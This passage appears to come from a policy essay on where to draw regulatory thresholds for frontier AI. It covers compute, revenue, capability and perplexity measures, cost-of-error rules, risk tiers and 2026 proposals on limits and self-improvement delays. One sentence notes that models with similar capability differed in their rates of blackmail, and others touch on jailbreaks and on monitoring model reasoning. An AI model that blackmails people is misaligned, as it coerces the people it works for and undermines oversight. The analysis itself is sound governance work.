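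The threshold therefore has to come down over time if it is meant to cover every model with a certain capability. But lowering it would bring in many more models. Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by June 2025, and the number must have grown since, because training runs have kept getting larger. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish and update a list of the models in its class.

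Erben and colleagues instead want to raise the threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP. They think the current one includes older models that probably pose no systemic risk, and that a regulator can examine only a limited number of models thoroughly. They aim to identify the ten to twenty most advanced. The lobby submission asks for the same increase and for the option of using capability tests instead of compute. The Commission can change the threshold, but it is still 10²⁵ in the consolidated text of the Act from 27 July 2026.

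Whether to raise the threshold over time depends on its purpose. If it is meant to give early warning of what the newest models can do, it should rise as training runs grow, even though older capabilities will spread to models below it. If it is meant to address a particular danger, such as help with a known weapon, there is no reason to cover only the ten most advanced models. A higher threshold could still be reasonable for that danger if society becomes better at coping with it, for instance because defenders use AI too.

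The two aims diverge quickly. If the threshold rose to 10²⁶ FLOP and efficiency improved threefold a year, then after two years a developer could stay just below the new threshold and still match a model that would have taken 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train at the start, which is 90 times the present threshold.

### Compute as a first filter

Most defenders of compute thresholds don't claim compute measures risk. *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*, a paper from the research center GovAI, calls compute currently the most suitable measure for identifying models that deserve oversight and further scrutiny. Bommasani and colleagues are more skeptical and think compute should not be used alone, but they agree it may work best as a first filter that takes little effort to apply.

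A legal threshold can be a useful filter even if it often misclassifies individual models. Suppose developers release 200 models in a year and ten of them are dangerous. If 30 models are above the threshold, including nine of the dangerous ones, a regulator can test 30 models instead of 200 and miss only one dangerous model. Testing the other 21 takes some time and money, but shows that they are harmless.

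Dangerous models below the line are the greater problem. If better training methods later allow four of the ten dangerous models to fall below it, the regulator will miss four instead of one, and testing the models above the line won't reveal this. A regulator that relies on a filter therefore also needs to test a few models below the line or learn about them another way.

The EU's power to designate models can serve this purpose, and providers of harmless models above the line can contest the presumption. But unless a provider persuades the Commission otherwise, a model above the line is subject to all the systemic-risk duties, not just a closer look. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank on regulation, criticizes this reliance on a single number as a departure from technological neutrality, the principle that a law should not favor one technical method over another. A developer can indeed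 avoid the presumption by reaching the same capability with a method that uses less compute.

A filter also fails if companies decide for themselves whether a law covers them and nobody checks. Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier AI rule in New York that left this decision to companies, and hardly any reported that they were covered. Erben and colleagues suggest looking for models that perform unusually well for the compute their developers declare. This could expose false declarations, but it would also flag developers who reported their compute honestly and had found a better method. Flagging them could still be useful, because their models are the ones a compute threshold is most likely to miss.

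### What other tests would classify

Legislators could instead base a threshold on the developer's size, capability test results, or distance from the best existing model. Five hypothetical models show how much the choice matters.

| Model | Above the EU's 10²⁵ FLOP | Above California's lines for compute and revenue | Less than a year behind the best model | Could help someone make a biological weapon |
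|---|---|---|---|---|
| A large company's newest model, 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A large company's old model, 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Yes | No | No | No |
| A model from a start-up without sales, trained without biology texts, 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| A small company's efficient model, 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| A university's specialist biology model, 5 × 10²² FLOP | No | No | No | Yes |

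Each column divides the models differently, and only the first model is in all four classes. A biosecurity official would be concerned with the three models in the last column's class, two of which are below both compute thresholds.

**Developer size.** A revenue test exempts companies that can't afford lawyers and auditors, and a listed company's revenue is public. Used alone, it would also cover car makers and banks that have only begun to experiment with AI. Bommasani and colleagues advise against general tests of company size for this reason, and because small organizations can build very influential models, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did. Even leading developers such as Anthropic had few employees compared with large companies.

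California's law avoids part of this problem by requiring both a large training run and a large revenue for its heaviest duties. A bank without a frontier model isn't covered, however rich it is. But combining tests can only make the class smaller. The start-up in the table has some duties in California as a frontier developer, but it doesn't have to publish a safety framework until its revenue is large enough. The law still doesn't cover the small company's efficient model at all.

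An earlier California bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, would have set a threshold of $100 million in training costs. Cost indicates what a company can afford, but the same training run costs less as chips become cheaper, and two companies can pay very different prices for the same number of operations.

**Capability tests** are the most direct way to measure a danger such as a model helping someone carry out a cyberattack. A threshold based on them could cover efficient and specialist models that have the dangerous skill, and exclude a large model that lacks it. Developers' own capability thresholds already work this way. Bommasani and colleagues consider such tests promising for the law but see no agreement yet on which ones to trust.

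A law that set a threshold on a test score would also have to specify how to run the test. If the threshold were 80% on ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra would be below it on one harness and above it on the other. A company facing heavy duties above the threshold would have a reason to argue for the harness that gives the lower score. Test results also come too late for duties that apply during training.

Lawmakers could set thresholds by number of users instead, as the EU partly does when it designates models. This would identify models whose failure would disrupt many businesses at once. But it would miss a dangerous model with a few dozen users, and the developer of a model that anyone can download may not know how many people use it.

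**Distance from the frontier.** *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems that are at most a year behind the best on a broad set of capability benchmarks. The definition has no FLOP threshold, so efficiency gains don't make it outdated. It would include the small company's model in the table and exclude the large company's old one.

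The Epoch Capabilities Index can illustrate how such a line moves. The best model scored about 150 in the late summer of 2025 and 167 in September 2026, so a model scoring 155 in September 2026 was less than a year behind. A year later the line will be at 167 and that model will be outside the class, although its capabilities won't have changed and it will still be able to help with a biological weapon if it could in 2026.

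The speed of progress also affects how many models are in the class. If the best score had risen by only two points in a year, the line would have been at 165 and excluded most of the models just behind the leader. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has a similar definition, which covers models that outperform all others that have been in wide use for at least 12 months. If progress stopped for more than a year, only the best model could still meet it. Brundage and colleagues accept that a line based on time has this weakness, and that measures such as compute and revenue are easier for companies to predict.

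The distance could be measured in compute instead. Erben and colleagues suggest placing the line at a tenth of the largest known training run. If the largest run took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the line would be at 5 × 10²⁵. If the largest runs kept growing four to five times a year, as they have in the past, a model that set the record for training compute would fall below the line after about a year and a half. One company's exceptionally large run could lift the line above all its rivals' models, so Erben and colleagues also consider basing the line on the general trend in training compute.

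The university's biology model is outside every frontier definition of this kind because its general capability is poor. It might also fall outside the EU's power to designate models, which covers only general-purpose models. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a law could set one threshold for general capability and others for specific dangers, and apply to any model that crosses at least one of them. If someone tested the university's model, a threshold for biology would then include it.

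## How should duties be attached to a quantity that varies continuously?

Safety levels and compute thresholds both divide a continuous quantity. The objection to any such line is that a model just above it is almost identical to one just below it, so treating them differently seems arbitrary. The usual reply is that laws often draw such lines. A driver at 51 kilometers per hour is hardly more dangerous than one at 49, but a speed limit of 50 still prevents accidents.

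### What a line needs to be justified

The objection is a version of an ancient puzzle about heaps. Removing one grain from a heap of sand never seems to stop it from being a heap, yet if you keep removing grains, eventually no heap is left. Philosophers disagree about where this reasoning goes wrong. Timothy Williamson argues in *Vagueness* (1994) that a heap stops being one at an exact number of grains, but nobody can know that number. Kit Fine argued in 1975 that many precise boundaries are equally acceptable, and that something is definitely a heap only if it counts as a heap under all of them.

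Both accounts allow a legislator to choose a line within the range of unclear cases. A voting age of 17 or 19 would be about as defensible as 18, while 6 or 40 would not. The comparison with speed limits therefore justifies drawing a line somewhere in that range, but not at any particular point. It also gives no reason to expect models on the same side of the line to be alike in other ways.

A legislator could also regulate without setting a threshold. Lawyers distinguish rules, such as "do not exceed 50," from standards, such as "drive at a reasonable speed." Louis Kaplow, in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), argues that rules take more work to write and standards take more work to apply, so rules suit situations that come up often. Millions of people drive every day, but developers release few frontier models in a year. A regulator could judge each model individually, which weakens the case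 for a rule. However, developers need to know their duties before they start training, and a standard leaves them more room to argue that their own models meet it. A law can combine the two by using a rule for when a developer must show that its model is safe and a standard for what counts as showing it.

### Deriving the line from the cost of errors

A regulator can make two mistakes about a model. It can treat a dangerous model as harmless, which costs $C_m$ (a miss), or a harmless one as dangerous, which costs $C_f$ (a false alarm). If the probability that the model is dangerous is $p$, doing nothing has an expected cost of $pC_m$ and imposing the duty has an expected cost of $(1-p)C_f$. Imposing it is cheaper when

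$$p > \frac{C_f}{C_f + C_m}.$$

If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the regulator should act when the probability that a model is dangerous exceeds 1/21, or about 5%. A model with a 15% chance of being dangerous is probably harmless, but on these figures the regulator should still treat it as dangerous.

This supports OpenAI's decision in August 2026 to tighten controls on GPT-6 Astra when it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level. But "cannot rule out" is too broad as a general standard, because a developer can almost never rule out a danger completely. The cost rule instead requires an estimate of the danger's probability and a limit on that probability.

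*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) proposes a similar treatment of uncertain cases. Under this scheme, a model whose developer has not yet shown that it is safe gets the narrowest access its tier allows, or goes provisionally into the next higher tier until the developer supplies the evidence. That gives the developer, who is best placed to run the tests, a reason to run them.

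To turn the probability into a line on a capability scale, the regulator also needs to know how the chance of danger rises with the score. Take an invented curve on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) on which a model scoring $s$ is dangerous with probability $\sigma(0.4(s-160))$. Danger is then as likely as not at 160, and the line lies at

$$s^* = 160 - \frac{\ln(C_m/C_f)}{0.4}.$$

| Cost of a miss compared with a false alarm | Act when the probability exceeds | Line on the index |
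|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 33% | 158.3 |
| 20 times | 4.8% | 152.5 |
| 200 times | 0.5% | 146.8 |

Each tenfold increase in the cost ratio lowers the line by about 5.8 points. The best models have gained about 15 points a year, so if two people's estimates of this ratio differ by a factor of a hundred, their lines would be only about nine months of progress apart. The gap is this small only if the score predicts danger well. With a slope of 0.1 instead of 0.4, the same disagreement would separate the lines by 46 points, or about three years. Improving the test can therefore do more to settle where the line should go than arguing about costs.

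The rule also assumes that the duty prevents all of the harm. If a safeguard would prevent only half, a regulator who thinks a miss is 20 times as bad as an unnecessary duty should impose the duty only if the probability of harm exceeds 1/11, or about 9%.

### Whose costs?

Estimates of the harm from acting too early and from acting too late vary widely. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, warns that premature rules could be badly designed and obstruct progress, but that moving too slowly could mean tolerating high levels of risk. Research mature enough to settle the matter could take decades, so he suggests that companies adopt rough commitments early and keep revising them, as they do with their products. If a commitment is easy to correct, a false alarm does less harm, which is a reason to act sooner, but a developer can also drop the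 commitment more easily when it becomes inconvenient.

In *Risk Tiers*, a memo from an expert meeting held by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) want regulators to count the benefits lost when a model stays unreleased. But they doubt that anyone can yet do so reliably. It is unclear, for example, how to weigh a rise in national income against the expected deaths from a terrorist attack. For now, they would focus on harms. But a rule that gave no weight to false alarms would classify every model with any chance of being dangerous as dangerous. Anyone who tolerates some risk is therefore implicitly putting a value on the benefits.

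The disagreement is widest over stopping development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, because AI will bring great benefits and authoritarian states must not build it first. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) wants AI companies to pause their research as soon as possible while the United States seeks an international agreement. He doubts that developers are only a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligent AI. The two disagree about both how probable the danger is and how harmful a false alarm would be, so they would reach different answers even if they agreed on a formula.

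### Steps, tiers and slopes

A false alarm does little harm if the duty is to write a report, but a lot if the duty is to withhold a product. The same model can therefore warrant a report but not a ban on release. If the three cost ratios in the table are those for a report, strict filters and a ban on release, developers would have to report on models above 146.8, apply strict filters to models above 152.5 and withhold models above 158.3.

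A single step is simpler to administer but fits these costs poorly. If all three duties began at 152.5, the developer of a model at 152 would have no duties, while the developer of a model at 153 would have to withhold it, even though on the invented curve such a model is harmless 94% of the time. Tiers avoid this, but they create three lines to dispute instead of one.

A duty can also grow with the score. A law might require ten days of testing by outside experts for every index point above 145, so a model at 150 would need 50 days and one at 153 would need 80. A one-point error in the score would then change the duty by ten days rather than switching all of it on or off. Toh and Jain use something similar within their middle tier, where developers could release the weakest models openly under a license, while the strongest would require registration, identity checks and monitoring.

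Some duties can't increase gradually, since a developer can't half-release a model. A threshold only requires the index to put models in the right order, but a sliding duty such as "ten days per point" also requires a point to mean the same thing at 150 as at 170. Lewis's argument that capability scales have no meaningful intervals is therefore a stronger objection to sliding duties than to thresholds.

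### A margin below the line

Developers test periodically, so a model can cross a threshold between tests. If capability rises by 15 index points a year and a developer tests every three months, a model can gain 15 × 0.25 = 3.75 points before the next test. Safeguards that have to be ready at 152.5 should therefore be ready once a model scores about 148.5, a margin of about 4 points. If the test can underestimate capability by 2 points, the margin should be about 6. A developer whose models improve in large steps needs a larger margin than the average trend suggests, because a single new model could gain 7 or 8 points over the last.

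Caputo and colleagues call such margins safety buffers. They would base the size of each buffer on the measurement error for that danger, and make buffers larger in the higher tiers, where a mistake does more damage. A developer would need stronger evidence to justify a smaller buffer in those tiers.

The cost rule already accounts for uncertainty about whether a model with a given score is dangerous, so the margin should cover only uncertainty about the model's current score. A regulator who also widens the margin for the first kind of uncertainty counts it twice and sets the threshold too low.

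### Joining several measures

Rules that use more than one measure have to join them with "and" or "or." Anthropic's legislative proposal of June 2026 uses both. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, it would apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. A start-up without sales that spends $1.2 billion a year on AI research would be covered if it trained a model with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A company with $3 billion in AI revenue would not be covered if its largest training run used 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, no matter how capable the model was. Anthropic proposes reviewing the criteria every year and eventually replacing compute with capability.

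Toh and Jain assign a system the highest tier indicated by any one of four factors: its capability, its autonomy, the domain it works in, and its declared use and safety record. A study assistant offered for education would be a candidate for the lowest tier. If it could also work for long periods with authority to act outside the chat, its autonomy would put it in the top tier.

A regulator that uses several tests can impose a duty on models that fail any one of them or only on models that fail all of them. The first rule misses fewer dangerous models but flags more harmless ones. Suppose there are four independent tests, each of which catches 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. If failing any one test triggers the duty, the regulator misses one in 10,000 dangerous models but wrongly flags 19% of harmless ones. If a model has to fail all four, false alarms almost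 disappear, but the regulator catches only 66% of dangerous models. Real tests overlap, so the difference between the rules would be smaller. When a miss does much more harm than a false alarm, it is usually better to impose the duty after any single failure.

### Stopping just short

People who know where a threshold is can change their behavior to stay on the better side of it. Many French labor laws apply to firms with 50 or more employees. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, show that French firms cluster just below that size and that their number drops sharply at 50. Japan set weaker fuel-economy targets for heavier cars, in steps by weight, which gave carmakers a reason to build heavier cars. Ito and Sallee (2018), in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, found that car models clustered at weights just heavy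 enough to qualify for a weaker target.

If each extra index point earns an AI developer $5 million and crossing a line adds $20 million in duties, a model 3 points above the line earns $15 million more than one at the line but costs $20 million more. The developer would do better to stop at the line unless it could build a model more than 4 points above it, so models would cluster just below the line and leave a gap above it. A researcher who later tested for clusters could find a real gap between two groups of models, created by the law. If the duties instead cost $2 million per point, each extra point would still earn $3 million after duties, and developers would have no reason to stop.

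Stopping just below a threshold isn't always bad. If developers build weaker models to avoid a duty, the public faces less danger, which was the purpose of the duty. The harm comes when a developer lowers a model's score without lowering its capability. Regulators can make this harder by choosing the harness used for testing and looking more closely at models just below the threshold.

### Classifying the risk instead of the model

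Most of the designs above use capability as a stand-in for harm. Caputo and colleagues would instead classify systems by expected harm, based on its likelihood and severity. In their example, a 1% chance of serious harm might be acceptable and a 5% chance unacceptable. They recommend numerical estimates for dangers such as cyberattacks, where defenders have long experience and records of past incidents. For harms that are hard to measure, they would define tiers by scenarios, and rely on capability alone only when scenarios don't work either.

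A system's tier can then change while its model stays the same, for example if someone discovers a new jailbreak or a new criminal group acquires the skill to use the model's capabilities. Caputo and colleagues therefore want developers to classify a system repeatedly, from before training until after release. They also conclude that an extremely capable system may be unacceptable whatever safeguards it has, if attackers can remove or bypass them.

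Duties can be attached to such tiers in two ways. Under a risk budget, the developer may choose any safeguards that bring the risk below a limit. For example, a system might create a 4% yearly chance of a serious attack where the limit is 1%. Filters that prevent 70% of attacks would leave 1.2%, and identity checks that stop 60% of the remainder would leave 0.48%, so the developer could meet the limit by using both. A risk budget rewards developers for finding cheaper safeguards, but it depends on trustworthy estimates of how well each one works. Alternatively, a regulator can prescribe safeguards for each tier. Caputo and colleagues think this may be better while the science is young, or if regulators don't trust companies to balance cost against risk.

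In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) argue that limits on risk are more principled than limits on capability, because they directly set how much danger is too much, but are also much harder to check. They therefore recommend that a company first decide how much risk is acceptable, use that to set its capability thresholds, and then base its decisions mainly on those thresholds. The company could then explain why it chose those thresholds and would know when to change them. For example, if defenders became better at stopping attacks, the same limit on risk would allow a higher capability threshold.

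### Comparing a model with one already tested

A regulator can also compare a new model with an earlier one instead of setting a fixed score. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, lightens some duties, including outside evaluation, for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The new model must score no higher than the reference on quick tests, apart from negligible error. It must also raise no materially different risk scenarios and have no known difference in design, tendencies or safeguards that would foreseeably increase the risk.

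The last condition matters because models with similar capability scores can behave very differently, as they did in their rates of blackmail. But it covers only known differences, and a developer that runs only quick capability tests may not discover that a new model's tendencies have changed.

Comparisons can also bring back the puzzle of the heap. If each model only had to resemble the one before it, many negligible differences could add up to a large one. The code limits this drift by requiring that any reference model released after the code has itself had a full assessment.

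Caputo and colleagues propose a related shortcut for testing older models when someone invents a technique that makes them more capable. They suggest that evaluators could test one representative of each group of models with similar compute and data, but add that researchers still need to establish whether models in the same group respond alike to such a technique.

### The proposals of November 2026

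Most capability thresholds concern dangers that somebody has already thought of. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026), chief scientist Jakub Pachocki argues that better text prediction gives models new abilities that nobody planned or tests for. He wants developers to agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" and not to cross them until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behavior. One such milestone would be a successor to today's practice of monitoring the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers.

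Pachocki reports log-perplexity on OpenAI's internal code. Lower values mean better predictions. The third column below assumes natural logarithms, which are usual in this field.

| Model | Log-perplexity | As uncertain as a choice among | Abilities that Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 tokens | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 tokens | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
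| An unnamed later model | 0.76 | 2.1 tokens | Groundbreaking mathematics |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 tokens | Further transformative abilities, as yet unknown |

The last row is a forecast, not a proposed limit. Pachocki gives no number for the first limit. Choosing one is hard because, as he stresses, nobody knew beforehand which abilities would appear at which value. The cost rule can't determine a limit without a curve that links the score to danger.

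Perplexity also doesn't reflect improvements that come after the first stage of training. Pachocki concedes that step-by-step reasoning makes models drastically more capable without lowering their perplexity. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's perplexity values barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A limit slightly beyond GPT-4's value would have allowed most of the progress made in that period. The "other measurements" would have to detect such gains, so they would need to be alternatives to perplexity rather than additional requirements. OpenAI has not specified how it would combine them.

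Scores from different developers are also hard to compare. Microsoft reported a log-perplexity of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base, close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. The two figures are comparable only because Microsoft had access to OpenAI's test data and splits text into tokens the same way. Mowshowitz also reports Toby Ord's concern that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artifact of measurement. Researchers at Google DeepMind object that a low score does not prove accuracy, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

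Eight days after Pachocki's essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, set out two principles in *People must remain in control of the future*. The first is that there should be evolving limits on "how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people." The second is the proposal, already described, that developers show their safeguards are sufficient before passing each of a series of common thresholds based partly on perplexity.

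Perplexity does not measure the quantity in the first principle, because it doesn't usefully compare models with people. Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that people were worse at predicting the next token than even fairly small language models, which were far less intelligent than people in most other ways. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that the essay also leaves open where the first limit lies, who would check compliance and what would happen to a developer that crossed it.

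Amodei published his essay on the same day and wants the limits written into law. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, a qualified agency would set capability thresholds, and the government could block the training or deployment of models that passed them without matching improvements in safety. He doesn't propose values for the thresholds either. Lifland prefers to cap the compute that developers use for AI research. A cap doesn't require anyone to judge whether a model's safeguards are good enough, but it also slows harmless research.

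Amodei's other proposal concerns recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better ones. In a passage that Lifland quotes, he calls it "a broad spectrum of activities," from writing code that filters data to designing a successor without human involvement, and asks for a principled way to draw a line between the extremes. He proposes that developers wait, initially for 60 to 90 days, before using a model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve future frontier models. Anthropic has begun experimenting with a 14-day delay. Lifland's group estimates, with high uncertainty, that the 60-to-90-day delay would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months.

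That estimate assumes the delay applies to every small improvement. If "significantly greater" instead meant at least 3 index points above the previous model, a developer could release a series of models 2.9 points apart and never have to wait. To prevent this, the law would have to compare each new model with the last one that went through the waiting period.
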